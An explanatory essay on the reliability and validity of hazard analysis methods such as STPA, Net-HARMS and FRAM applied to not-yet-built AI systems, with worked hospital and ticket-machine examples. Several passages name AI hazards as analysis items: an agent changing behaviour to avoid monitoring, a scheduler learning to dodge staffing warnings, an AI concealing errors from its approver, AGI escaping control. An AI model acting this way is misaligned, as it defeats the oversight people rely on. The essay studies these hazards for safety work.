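# How reliable is systematic hazard analysis of hypothetical future AI systems?

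## What it means for a hazard list to be reliable

Hazard analysis is a structured procedure for listing the dangerous states a system could get into, and how it could get into them, before any harm occurs. Engineers developed it for chemical plants, missiles, nuclear power and aircraft. Since about 2020, some safety researchers have applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do the full range of human cognitive work, and more recently to the most capable AI systems in use inside laboratories. Nobody has built an AGI, so analysts studying AGI work from a written description of an envisioned system and treat that system as if it existed.

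Suppose two teams of experienced safety engineers receive the same description of a future AI system that would run a national electricity grid. The first team mostly lists hazards involving human operators who no longer understand what the system is doing. The second team lists corrupted sensor readings and the risk that the system keeps prices low by running the grid with no reserve capacity. Only a few items appear on both lists. Engineers could switch on an ordinary machine and watch what it does, but this system hasn't been built, so whoever commissioned the work has to decide how much to trust two different lists without that evidence.

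That decision depends on the method's reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently the method produces the same list when the same analyst repeats it or a different analyst uses it. An analyst may be a person, a team or an AI model. Validity is how closely the list matches the system's actual hazards.

### Hazards, losses and risk

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the clearest definitions of a loss and a hazard. It is a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a diagram of who controls what. A loss is harm to anything that stakeholders value and are unwilling to lose, such as lives, property, a mission or a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. At a nuclear power station, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, the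 wind direction and the nearness of a city are outside conditions, and the deaths that may follow are the loss. Engineers treat the release as the hazard because they can prevent it, whereas they can't control the wind. For the imagined grid, the hazard would be running without reserve capacity, and the bad conditions would be a power station tripping on the coldest night of the year.

This definition excludes some things that people often list as hazards. It excludes brake failure, which is a possible cause of a hazard, located in one component. It also excludes "aircraft in flight", because although an aircraft in flight could crash, flying is its purpose and not a state to prevent. The international standards are looser. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that defines a hazard as any source of potential harm, and gives high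 voltage as an example. So two teams' lists can differ partly because one team listed states and the other listed causes. The lists can also differ in level of detail. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards for the whole system, while a team that records every component fault may fill pages. Agreeing on definitions beforehand should remove this part of the disagreement, though not the rest.

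Safety standards define risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The general standard for risk management defines it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as harms. A hazard list contains no probabilities. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, argues that this is normal early in a design, when the figures usually do not exist and rough judgments of likelihood are enough to set priorities.

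### Why engineers analyse systems before building them

Early aircraft designers mostly worked by building the best aircraft they could, flying it until something went wrong, fixing the fault and flying it again. *The History of System Safety* calls this the fly-fix-fly approach and says it worked best with aircraft that flew low and slow. It was unsuitable for nuclear weapons or space travel, where the first accident might be intolerable.

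The American missile programme of the 1950s showed what can go wrong without systematic analysis. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and many problems where these parts met went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of the missiles becoming operational. Investigators traced a large share of these early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. The contract for the next major missile, Minuteman, required a formal safety programme. Leveson contrasts this history with commercial aviation and nuclear power, which also had to satisfy a worried public but changed their designs slowly enough for experience to build up. AI development looks much more like the missile programme than like either of those industries.

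In the 1960s, the chemical industry's safety rules came from past accidents, and plants were growing and processes changing too fast for the rules to keep up. Ken Gee, a production manager at the British company ICI, applied the company's technique for examining management decisions to the design of a new phenol plant. The work took three days a week for four months. Flavell-While writes in *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of the ICI safety adviser, that it revealed many hazards nobody would otherwise have foreseen and became the first recognisable hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

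In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They argued that companies trying to build AGI should at least know these techniques, but conceded that the techniques would not be enough. They defined AGI as AI that performs as well as or better than humans on "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". They also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that such companies should assess risks before releasing a system, and 94% that they should do so before training one.

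AI companies' safety frameworks often rely on fixed tests that trigger precautions once a model's score passes a threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that these tests show only that a capability exists, not how probable or severe the resulting harm would be. Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to the states that could produce it, including those of the people and organisations around the model. It does not supply probabilities either, but it gives an assessor specific states to assign them to.

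The use of established hazard techniques on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) is at an early stage, and Ziosi and colleagues describe it as comparatively limited. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured arguments that an AI system is safe, finds it unclear which hazardous events an analyst of such a system should identify.

### Kinds of reliability and validity

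Engineers also use "reliability" for hardware. Leveson defines the reliability of a valve as the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. Reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though every component worked as specified. Its landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. The reliability of a hazard analysis, by contrast, concerns the method and the people using it, and it comes in several kinds.

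A station ticket machine is a convenient example because ergonomists (researchers who study how people work with machines) have tested their methods on real ones. The "hazards" here are only passengers' mistakes, but the same reasoning applies to other hazards.

| Kind | Question | Example at a ticket machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, same analyst | Does one analyst produce the same list twice? | An engineer lists passengers' likely mistakes, then repeats the exercise a month later |
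| Reliability, different analysts | Do two people with the same method produce the same list? | Two engineers work alone from the same drawings |
| Reliability, different teams | Do groups produce the same list after discussion? | The manufacturer and the railway each submit one agreed list |
| Reliability, different methods | Do two methods lead to the same list? | One engineer follows the passenger's steps, another the machine's internal states |
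| Construct validity | Does the method rest on a sound theory? | The method treats mistakes as wrong turns on the way to a goal, and passengers do go wrong that way |
| Content validity | Do its users find the method credible? | Station staff recognise their own machine in the terms of the analysis |
| Concurrent validity | Does the list match what happens now? | Observers compare the list with mistakes at a machine already in the station |
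| Predictive validity | Does the list match what happens later? | An engineer works from the drawings, and observers check the list after installation |

The four kinds of validity follow Neville Stanton's account in Salmon, Read and colleagues, *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2020), where seven researchers each answer the same questions in their own words. Other writers use the labels differently. Psychologists who build tests usually use "content validity" to mean how fully a test covers its subject. Baber and Stanton, in *Task Analysis for Error Identification*, ask about "face validity", whether a method appears to deal with the problem it is meant for, which is close to Stanton's sense of credibility. Labels for reliability vary too. Consistency within one analyst is normally called "intra-analyst" and consistency between analysts "inter-analyst", but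 Stanton and Baber reverse the terms in *Error by design*. Comparing figures across studies therefore requires checking what the researchers did rather than relying on the label.

Different kinds of reliability can give quite different figures for the same method. In *Error by design*, students used one of two structured methods to predict the mistakes people would make with a confectionery vending machine, and repeated the analysis on three occasions. The correlations between occasions were about 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Stanton and Baber call this moderate and suggest that the students' inexperience may explain it. Baber and Stanton report an impressive correlation of about 0.9 between expert users of the same methods, but the figure comes from only two people.

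Concurrent and predictive validity differ only in timing and are easily confused. In *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, Baber and Stanton (1996) used their own method to predict mistakes at London Underground ticket machines and compared the predictions with more than 300 observed purchases. The method predicted 10 of the 15 kinds of mistake that passengers made. They present this as predictive validity, but the machines were already in use and observers had already recorded the mistakes, so it is concurrent validity by the definition Stanton gives in 2020. The result still has practical value because they found that the analysis took far less time than watching passengers. It does not show that the same method would work on a machine nobody had yet used.

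### How agreement and accuracy come apart

Suppose passengers at a new ticket machine make five kinds of mistake. They pay before choosing a ticket, choose the wrong zone, insert a coin the machine rejects, leave without their change, or leave without the ticket. Two engineers analyse the machine with a checklist that covers only its buttons. Both write down "chooses the wrong zone" and "presses two buttons at once". Their lists are identical, so the checklist is perfectly reliable on this trial, even though both engineers missed four of the five real mistakes and included one that no passenger makes.

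Now a ticket clerk and a maintenance engineer each analyse the machine from their own experience. The clerk lists paying too early and choosing the wrong zone, and the engineer lists the rejected coin and the forgotten ticket. Their lists don't overlap, but each contains twice as many real mistakes as using the checklist produced, and together they cover four of the five real mistakes.

Paul Salmon describes the same pattern in practice. He writes that analysts from different parts of an organisation produce "entirely different analyses", and that the combined result is more valid. Dallat, Salmon and Goode report a compatible result in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. This method, Net-HARMS, looks for failures in tasks and for new risks where failed tasks interact. They found high validity once they had pooled the participants' lists. They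 developed the method themselves, so a test by outsiders would carry more weight.

Stanton and Baber seem to take the opposite position, that a method with poor reliability cannot be highly valid, although a highly reliable one may have little validity. For lists made by individual analysts, this follows almost from arithmetic. If a system has ten hazards and each of two analysts finds eight, their lists must share at least six, because 8 + 8 − 10 = 6. More generally, if each analyst finds a fraction *h* of the real hazards, they must have at least 2*h* − 1 of them in common, and this minimum falls to zero when *h* is one half. The clerk and the engineer each found two-fifths, so their lists could have no hazards in common. Merging avoids this limit because it produces one list from the whole group, and its reliability would be tested by comparing that list with a second group's merged list.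 Ergonomists still dispute how much agreement to demand of individual analysts.

The same arithmetic is somewhat useful even when there is no answer key. Suppose the two teams analysing the imagined grid each list ten hazards and have only two in common. Together they have named eighteen different items. If all eighteen are real hazards, each team missed at least eight. If some are not, at least one team has listed items that aren't hazards. Wide disagreement is therefore evidence of error, even if nobody has observed the system. Close agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because both teams read the same description and may well have had the same training.

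### Why nobody can yet test a list of AGI hazards against events

Predictive validity is the kind that matters most for AGI, since the list is meant to warn people about a system before it arrives. Salmon holds that methods of this sort can identify the kinds of behaviour a system might show but cannot predict when and where something will happen, so a fair test would not require dates. Observers would instead check whether the finished system enters the listed states, and whether it enters dangerous states that the analysts left off.

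Checking a hazard list against real mistakes requires an existing system and watching people use it many times. In observations of ticket machine users, the first 20 purchases revealed 90% of the types of mistake, and no new type appeared after the 75th. AGI doesn't exist yet, so there are no observations to check a list against.

Even the arrival of an AGI would not quickly show whether a hazard list was reliable. A hazard causes a loss only in bad conditions. For example, a chemical plant can release toxic gas without harming anyone if the wind carries it away from people. If a listed hazard has caused no loss after some years, the analysts may have been wrong to list it, or the bad conditions may not have occurred yet. Observers could avoid this problem by recording dangerous states instead of losses, but only if they had close access to the system.

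Hazard lists are also hard to confirm because people act on them. Developers who read one and redesign the system may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Gemma Read, another of the seven researchers in the 2020 paper, similarly says that a senior manager who reviews a model of the organisation may start to make different decisions, after which the model's predictions no longer apply. For the gravest hazards, such as a permanent loss of human control, nobody should want the confirming event to happen.

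Records of past AI failures help only a little in checking a list of AGI hazards. Ziosi and colleagues recommend incident databases as a source of possible events, but warn that many depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that attracted publicity. These databases also cannot include kinds of failure that have not happened yet, which may be the important ones for AGI. For now, analysts can check their list mainly against other lists, including those of experts who also have no experience with AGI.

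## Choosing a method: how each one generates hazards

The hazards an analyst lists depend heavily on the method. With most methods, the analyst divides the system into pieces, such as components, tasks or commands, and applies a fixed set of prompts to each piece. Each pairing of a piece with a prompt is a cell. If the analyst can think of a plausible way for something to go wrong in a cell, they write it down, and otherwise they leave the cell blank. Analysts using different methods therefore consider different cells. When Hulme, McLean and colleagues (2021) applied STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS to elite women's road cycling in *Systems thinking-based risk assessment methods applied to sports performance*, the three lists differed in both the number and the types of risk.

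| Method | Starting material | Prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Steps of a process and their intended results | Guide words such as "more than" | Deviations, with causes and consequences |
| FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) | List of components | How could this part fail? | Component failures and their effects |
| SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) | Breakdown of a person's task | Error types that fit the kind of step | Human errors and remedies |
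| STPA | Diagram of who controls what | Four ways a command can be unsafe | Unsafe commands and the scenarios behind them |
| Net-HARMS | Tasks across an organisation and the links between them | Ways a task can fail | Task risks, and new risks where failures interact |
| EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, Broken Links) | Networks of tasks, people and information | What if this link fails? | Effects of broken links |
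| WDA-BN (Work Domain Analysis, Broken Nodes) | Hierarchy from the system's purposes down to its objects | What if this node fails? | Effects of broken nodes |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Functions and how they depend on each other | What if several vary at once? | Harmful combinations of ordinary variation |

### Guide words, component failures and human errors

In HAZOP, which began with ICI's phenol plant, a team combines each step of a process with guide words such as "not done", "more than" and "later than". For the step "pump coolant into the reactor", the team uses "later than" to work out what happens if the coolant arrives late. The team needs a fairly complete design, because nobody can recognise a deviation without knowing the intended result.

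In FMEA, the analyst lists components, works out how each could fail and traces the effects on the whole system. A coolant pump, for example, might stop, leak or run too fast. Engineers have seen pumps fail many times, so they can do this analysis with some confidence. A neural network has no comparable list of parts with familiar ways of failing, although Koessler and Schuett cite two attempts to adapt FMEA to AI.

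SHERPA covers the mistakes people make when carrying out a task. Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, describe eight steps. The analyst first breaks the task into goals and smaller operations, then classifies each operation as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each class has its own list of possible errors: ten for actions, six for checks, three each for retrieval and communication, and two for selections. The analyst keeps the credible ones. In the review's example of programming a video recorder, inserting the cassette is an action, and the analysts kept two errors: putting the cassette in the wrong way round and not putting it in at all. For each error, the analyst then considers its consequences, the chance to recover from it, its probability, whether it is critical, and possible remedies.

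SHERPA's probability step is a problem for future systems. The method rates an error's probability as "low" if the error has never occurred. No errors have occurred with a system that doesn't exist yet, so all of them would be rated low unless an expert overrode the rule. An analyst using SHERPA on a future system should probably leave the probability column blank.

### Harm when no part has failed

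The main argument for systems methods comes from accidents like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which every part worked as specified. Leveson and Thomas give another example, in which a US Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front during a planned test. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile instead. An FMEA table has no row for this, because neither the pilot nor the software nor the missile failed.

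Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to the assumptions behind analysing parts separately. This works if components operate independently, behave the same way alone as in the whole system, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can study two components at a time. Simple electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems with a lot of software often don't.

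Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to AI, holding that design choices about the model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, so the analysis has to include the setting, the people affected and the institutions responsible. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent. In one of their scenarios, staff correctly see that they need to shut the agent down, but the company's decision procedure is so slow that the agent produces harmful output first. Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP because it relies on steps with a clear design intent, and FMEA because it covers the failures of individual components. They also rejected fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of failures to a triggering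 event, because a gradual loss of control may have no such event.

These arguments show that component methods miss something, but not that any particular systems method will find it. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, in all the comparisons they know of. They developed STPA, so independent tests matter more. Component methods are still useful for the ordinary case in which a part fails.

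### STPA on a hospital rota

Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI scheduler to write its nursing rotas. The scheduler would read staff records and a forecast of patient numbers, then send a draft to a nurse manager, who would approve it or return it for changes. After approval, the scheduler would publish the rota and call in replacements when nurses were ill.

STPA has four steps. In the first, the analyst sets the system's boundary and lists losses and hazards. Here the losses might be harm to a patient and harm to a nurse from exhaustion. The analyst could write two hazards: a ward has fewer qualified nurses than its patients need, and a nurse works without the minimum rest. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "every ward must have enough qualified nurses for its patients". Leveson and Thomas warn against using "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the ward is in an unsafe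 state" leaves the reader to guess what the danger is.

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram in which commands run down and feedback runs up. A controller is anyone or anything that issues commands to another part of the system. The nurse manager can approve a draft or return it, and the scheduler can publish the rota or call in a replacement. The analyst has already made a debatable choice by treating the scheduler as a controller and leaving out the directors who set the staffing budget.

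In the third step, the analyst considers whether a hazard could follow if the controller does not give a command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short. Applying these four prompts to each of the four commands makes 16 cells, and this table fills in eight of them.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
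| Manager approves the draft | The old rota runs out and nobody has the night shift | Intensive care has no nurse trained to use a ventilator | The manager approves before that morning's sickness reports arrive | Not applicable |
| Scheduler calls in a replacement | A ward stays two nurses short | The replacement has just finished a night shift | The call goes out after the shift has started | Not applicable |

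All four commands are single acts, so the duration prompt doesn't apply to them, which leaves 12 cells. Another analyst might object that a published rota stays in force for a week, and add an entry for "in force too long".

In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command might fail to take effect. For example, the manager might approve a rota with no ventilator-trained nurse in intensive care because the staff records show each nurse's grade but not specialist training. The scheduler fills every shift with a nurse of the right grade, as the hospital specified, and reports that all shifts are full. The manager believes that the scheduler has checked specialist training. Leveson and Thomas call such beliefs the controller's process model, which is wrong here even though the software worked as specified and the manager did their job.

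The fourth step has no fixed grid to fill in, so an analyst can stop after one scenario or twenty. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because beginners get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### Net-HARMS on the same rota

Net-HARMS came out of research on camping and rafting trips. In *More than People, Equipment and Environment*, Dallat (2018) found that existing risk assessments mostly covered the immediate setting of an activity and little of its planning. The few methods that covered the wider system were too complicated for the people running the trips. Dallat, Salmon and Goode designed Net-HARMS for practitioners like these. They use the term "emergent risks" for new risks that arise when failures interact.

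The analyst starts by breaking the work into tasks. For the hospital, six will do:

1. A clerk updates the staff records.
2. The scheduler forecasts patient numbers.
3. The scheduler drafts the rota.
4. The manager reviews the draft.
5. The scheduler publishes the rota.
6. Ward staff and the scheduler cover absences.

The analyst then draws six links between tasks that affect each other. The records and the forecast both feed the draft, the draft feeds the review, the review feeds publication, and the published rota determines which absences need cover. Covering absences changes the hours nurses have worked, which feeds back into the records.

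In the first pass, the analyst applies a list of failure types to every task. This example uses five: someone omits the task, does it at the wrong time, does it inadequately, fails to pass on information, or passes on wrong information. Six tasks and five failure types make 30 cells. One entry might be that the clerk updates the records late.

In the second pass, the analyst takes each link and considers how a failure in one task could make the next task go wrong. If the clerk updates the records on Monday but the scheduler drafts the rota on Sunday, the draft may give an early shift to a nurse who worked the night before. If the draft reaches the manager late on Friday, the manager may approve it after a quick look. With five failure types at each end of a link, six links give up to 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 cells, and the two passes together give up to 180.

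Few analysts would work through all of these. If they carried forward only two credible failures from each task, the second pass would shrink to 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 cells and the total to 90. STPA gives four cells per command, while Net-HARMS gives up to *nm* + *lm*² cells for *n* tasks, *m* failure types and *l* links. Using ten failure types instead of five would therefore quadruple the second pass.

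The gap between 16 cells and 180 overstates the difference in effort, because much of the work in STPA comes in the open-ended fourth step. The two methods also draw attention to different problems. An analyst using Net-HARMS comes to late record-keeping straight away. Record-keeping is not a command in this STPA diagram, so an analyst using STPA would include its lateness only if they thought of it when explaining a bad rota.

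Some problems are easier to find with STPA. Suppose the scheduler fills a gap in one ward by calling in a nurse from another, as its rules allow, and leaves the second ward short. STPA prompts the analyst to look for commands that cause a hazard when the controller gives them. Net-HARMS starts from failed tasks, and this task succeeded. An analyst could still enter it as "done inadequately", but someone reading the prompts literally would leave the cell blank.

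Most of these entries are causes rather than hazards in the strict sense. The STPA analysis began with two hazards and produced up to 12 unsafe commands, each with several possible scenarios. Anyone comparing two lists has to decide which of these levels to compare.

### Breaking links and nodes

For EAST-BL, the analyst draws three networks: which tasks depend on each other, who communicates with whom, and how pieces of information are related. The analyst then breaks one link at a time and works out what would follow. In the hospital, if the link between a ward and the scheduler breaks, the scheduler doesn't learn that a nurse is ill. There is only one prompt, so the number of cells equals the number of links. The analyst has to decide which contacts are important enough to draw, and whether the scheduler belongs in the network of people.

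In WDA-BN, the analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of nodes, with its purposes at the top, then the values used to judge its success, then its functions, then its physical objects. Lines show which nodes support which, and nobody's tasks are listed. The analyst supposes that each node fails in turn and follows the lines to see what else is affected. For the hospital, one value might be "nurses get enough rest". If that node fails, the scheduler may fill every shift by working the same willing nurses to exhaustion, even though every task is done on time and every command is followed.

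This makes WDA-BN attractive for studying AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues applied it together with EAST-BL to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI, and sorted the resulting risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Several of these would be hard to identify from a list of component failures. However, the analysts still had to decide which purposes and values to put in the hierarchy, and they could only break nodes they had included.

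### FRAM and ordinary variation

Analysts use FRAM to look for harm that builds up while everyone performs acceptably. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each one by up to six aspects. For the manager's review of the rota, the input is the draft and the output is an approval. The precondition is up-to-date records, the resource is the manager's time, the control is the rule on minimum staffing, and the time aspect is a Friday deadline. Functions are coupled when the output of one becomes an aspect of another.

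The analyst then considers how each function varies on a normal day. For example, the draft might arrive an hour late, the ward might be busy, and the manager might check only the shifts that the scheduler has flagged. Any one of these would be harmless alone, but together they could let a dangerous rota through.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled their coding agent with six functions and found four such patterns. In one, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and confirms what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. In another, the company gradually loosens the policies that govern developers, the agent, code review and monitoring alike, so the safeguards weaken together. The researchers also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality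 management.

FRAM has no natural cell count. Even if each of six functions could run in only three ways, such as early, on time or late, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Analysts choose which ones to examine by looking for important couplings, so the results depend heavily on what they notice. Some analysts make the procedure more regular. *Identifying the Weaker Function Links in the Hazardous Chemicals Road Transportation System* takes its functions from a task breakdown and attaches specific failures, such as a shipper accepting unsuitable vehicles, to the links between them. This makes it closer to an analysis of broken links than to a search for ordinary variation.

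FRAM has three limits that matter for AI. First, it is meant for work that analysts can observe. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, and a system that does not exist yet has no work to observe. Second, it assumes that technical functions vary little, which is untrue of AI agents, so Carlucci and colleagues had to override that assumption. Third, and most serious for studies of AGI, it treats variation as the result of people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately changes its behaviour to avoid monitoring. STPA handles this case better, because the analyst can record an unsafe command without deciding whether it was a mistake or intentional.

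### Where the analyst has to judge

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which let others check the analyst's judgements but cannot remove them. The hospital example contains at least six such judgements.

| Judgement | Where it arises | A different choice for the hospital |
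|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Before the first step of every method | Including the supplier, who can update the scheduler or switch it off, adds two commands and eight STPA cells |
| Losses | Step one of STPA; in other methods, whenever the analyst decides that an outcome is bad | Adding "nurses resign" brings in rotas that are safe but unfair |
| Who counts as a controller | Step two of STPA; choice of members in EAST-BL's network of people | Treating the scheduler as the manager's tool removes its two commands from the diagram unless the analyst reassigns them to the manager |
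| Level of detail | Task breakdowns, diagrams, networks and hierarchies | Splitting "drafts the rota" into three tasks adds ten cells to the first pass of Net-HARMS |
| Which prompts are credible | Every cell | One analyst thinks the scheduler could learn to avoid triggering staffing warnings, and another dismisses the idea |
| How to merge similar items | Final list | "Replacement called too late" and "replacement not called" become one item or stay as two |

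The boundary is particularly hard to set for AI because the system may change after its release. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extend the STPA diagram to include the software that makes these changes, and have the analyst classify each kind of change by its effect on safety. In the mildest class, changes do not affect any safety-critical function. In the most demanding class, nobody can show in advance that the possible changes are safe, so the system must assess them while it runs. A hospital scheduler that kept retraining itself on the manager's past decisions might well belong in this class. The boundary can also extend far up the chain of control. OHS Body of Knowledge's *Systems and Systems Thinking* (2023) reproduces a general control diagram by Leveson that starts with the national legislature.

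The losses an analyst chooses determine whose harm the analysis covers. Carlucci and colleagues defined losses from the AI company's point of view, including loss of control over its own code, and left losses to society for a separate analysis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a similar choice about misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. An AI that flatters its users could reinforce their biases or harm them psychologically, but some definitions of misalignment exclude such harms so that analysts can concentrate on catastrophes. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting hazard lists aren't comparable without adjusting for scope.

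Judging credibility may be the weakest point for a future system. An engineer can draw on experience of pumps to reject "the pump runs backwards", but an analyst who rejects "the AI conceals its errors from the approver" is relying on a view about AI systems that don't exist yet. Recording the rejected cells, with a reason for each, would at least let a reviewer see where that view shaped the list.

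Analysts now also delegate some judgements to AI models. In the STPA part of their work, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to propose scenarios for each unsafe command and a separate instance to group them into types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios get considered, and they treat the results as candidates, not a complete list. The grouping matters as much as the proposing, because analysts can overlook a rare but serious scenario once it is placed in a broad category.

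### What AGI companies were advised to use

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett graded ten risk techniques for AGI companies. They strongly recommended three: taxonomies of risk, the Delphi technique for collecting expert forecasts, and matrices that rank risks by likelihood and consequence. The next grade contained scenario analysis, causal mapping, fishbone diagrams (which trace a risk back to its sources), and bow tie diagrams (which show a risk's causes, its consequences, and the safeguards on each side). They put STPA in the lowest grade, "encouraged", along with checklists and cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how events affect one another.

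Koessler and Schuett's ten techniques did not include Net-HARMS, EAST-BL, WDA-BN or FRAM. They left out techniques originally developed for hardware reliability and those meant to help people perform routine tasks reliably, though they thought both groups might become more relevant. They also doubted that fault trees and event trees (which work forward from a triggering event) could by themselves give deep insight into catastrophic AI risks.

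Two years later, Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Companies may do more than they publish. If they haven't adopted a structured method, the effort required seems a weak explanation on its own, since Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of Google's services.

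Outside researchers have shown more interest in STPA than its 2023 grade suggests. *From Silos to Systems (2024)* argues that analysts need to adapt it for AI, whose capabilities can be probabilistic and spread across many parts of a product. Mylius applied it to an AI agent inside a company, and Carlucci and colleagues did the same in 2026. Those two analyses relied on published material or an invented scenario, so they show that outsiders can carry out the procedure, but not that a company would use it to make decisions.

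STPA is probably the best method to start with for a system that has not been built. It needs only a diagram of who commands what, has a detailed public handbook and does not depend on the AI acting in good faith. Carlucci and colleagues suggest first using a related method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, in which analysts check a written concept for missing controllers, responsibilities and coordination. When they used it on published AI safety documents, they found a named authority for expanding an AI system's deployment but none for cutting it back. Using Net-HARMS after STPA would add routine work, such as record-keeping, that a control diagram can easily leave out. FRAM is better left until people are using the system and analysts can watch them work.

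## Describing an AI system that does not exist yet

Each of these methods starts from a diagram, list or network of the system's parts. For a working hospital, analysts can build one from manuals, records and interviews with staff. For an AGI, they first have to make up the system by deciding what it is for, what it can do, who supervises it and what surrounds it. They then look for hazards in their own description.

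The description limits which hazards analysts can find. If it contains only one AGI, no prompt will lead them to a hazard in which two AGIs work against each other. The description can also lead analysts to list hazards that the real system won't have. If they write that an AGI can change its own goals, they will probably list several dangers of changed goals, which will be irrelevant if the finished system lacks that ability.

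### The envisioned-world problem

Around 1999 and 2000, David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex technology, described the "envisioned world problem." Designers learn about a job by watching people do it today, but new technology will change the job, the skills it takes and the ways it can go wrong. So designers need to understand work that nobody does yet.

*Anticipating the effects of technological change* (Woods and Dekker, 2000) identifies four difficulties, all of which apply to the imagined AI that runs a national electricity grid. First, several futures are possible, so one engineer may picture a single national controller and another a set of competing regional ones. Second, each picture is underspecified, because neither engineer has settled details such as who may overrule the AI at night. Third, a picture may be poorly grounded, in that it ignores or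 contradicts research on how such changes affect people and their work. Fourth, the technology's advocates tend to be overconfident that it will have the effects they predict and no others.

*Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) treats statements about future work as hypotheses. Researchers who watched new technology arrive in real workplaces found that these hypotheses were "often quite wrong". A common error, which Woods calls the substitution myth, is to assume that a machine can take over one person's part of the work without changing the rest. In practice, the machine changes what the remaining people do, ties parts of the system more closely together and often speeds up the work.

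Woods also proposes a "law of stretched systems", according to which people use any improvement to get more work out of the system. In the Gulf War, for example, commanders used equipment designed to ease the burden on operators to demand more of them, according to one history of the war. The same could happen with the hospital's AI scheduler. Suppose it saves the nurse manager five hours a week. The analysts might describe the manager spending those hours checking drafts carefully, while the real hospital gives the manager three more wards to run. Hurried approval is a much more obvious hazard in the second case.

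Woods's paper is only a few pages long and gives good reasons for caution. It does not count how many predictions came true, so it provides no failure rate that an analyst could apply to a description of an AGI.

Some parts of a future system are easier to describe because known constraints will still apply. A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a Mars mission will face that delay whatever equipment the crew carries. On an electricity grid, supply will still have to match demand from moment to moment. Analysts can begin with constraints like these, then describe the work that people will need to do, and add the new technology last. This order makes it harder to build the whole description around what the technology's makers hope it will do. It helps less with the AGI itself, because analysts know of few constraints from which to predict its abilities.

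### Early descriptions of AGI

At the start of the decade, researchers who wanted to analyse AGI had few detailed descriptions to work from. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases in August 2020 for journal articles on the subject. They found 136 records, of which 16 met their criteria. They counted any non-human agent with human-level intelligence or above as AGI, so their review also covers superintelligent systems.

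Only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do. One was a survey about AGI in 12 occupations, self-driving vehicles and smart homes; another was about a malicious AI; and the third covered manufacturing, communication and technology. The other 13 discussed AGI in general. Eight of the 16 were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing legal or risk management standards, and one was the survey.

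McLean and colleagues sorted the risks in these articles into six categories:

- an AGI removing itself from its owners' control
- an AGI that has or develops unsafe goals
- the development of unsafe AGI
- poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management
- existential risks

These categories would not work as a hazard list because, in Leveson and Thomas's terms, inadequate management is a possible cause of a hazard and human extinction is a loss. They also overlap, since an AGI might escape control because of its unsafe goals and then threaten human existence. It is hard to be more precise without a specific system in mind.

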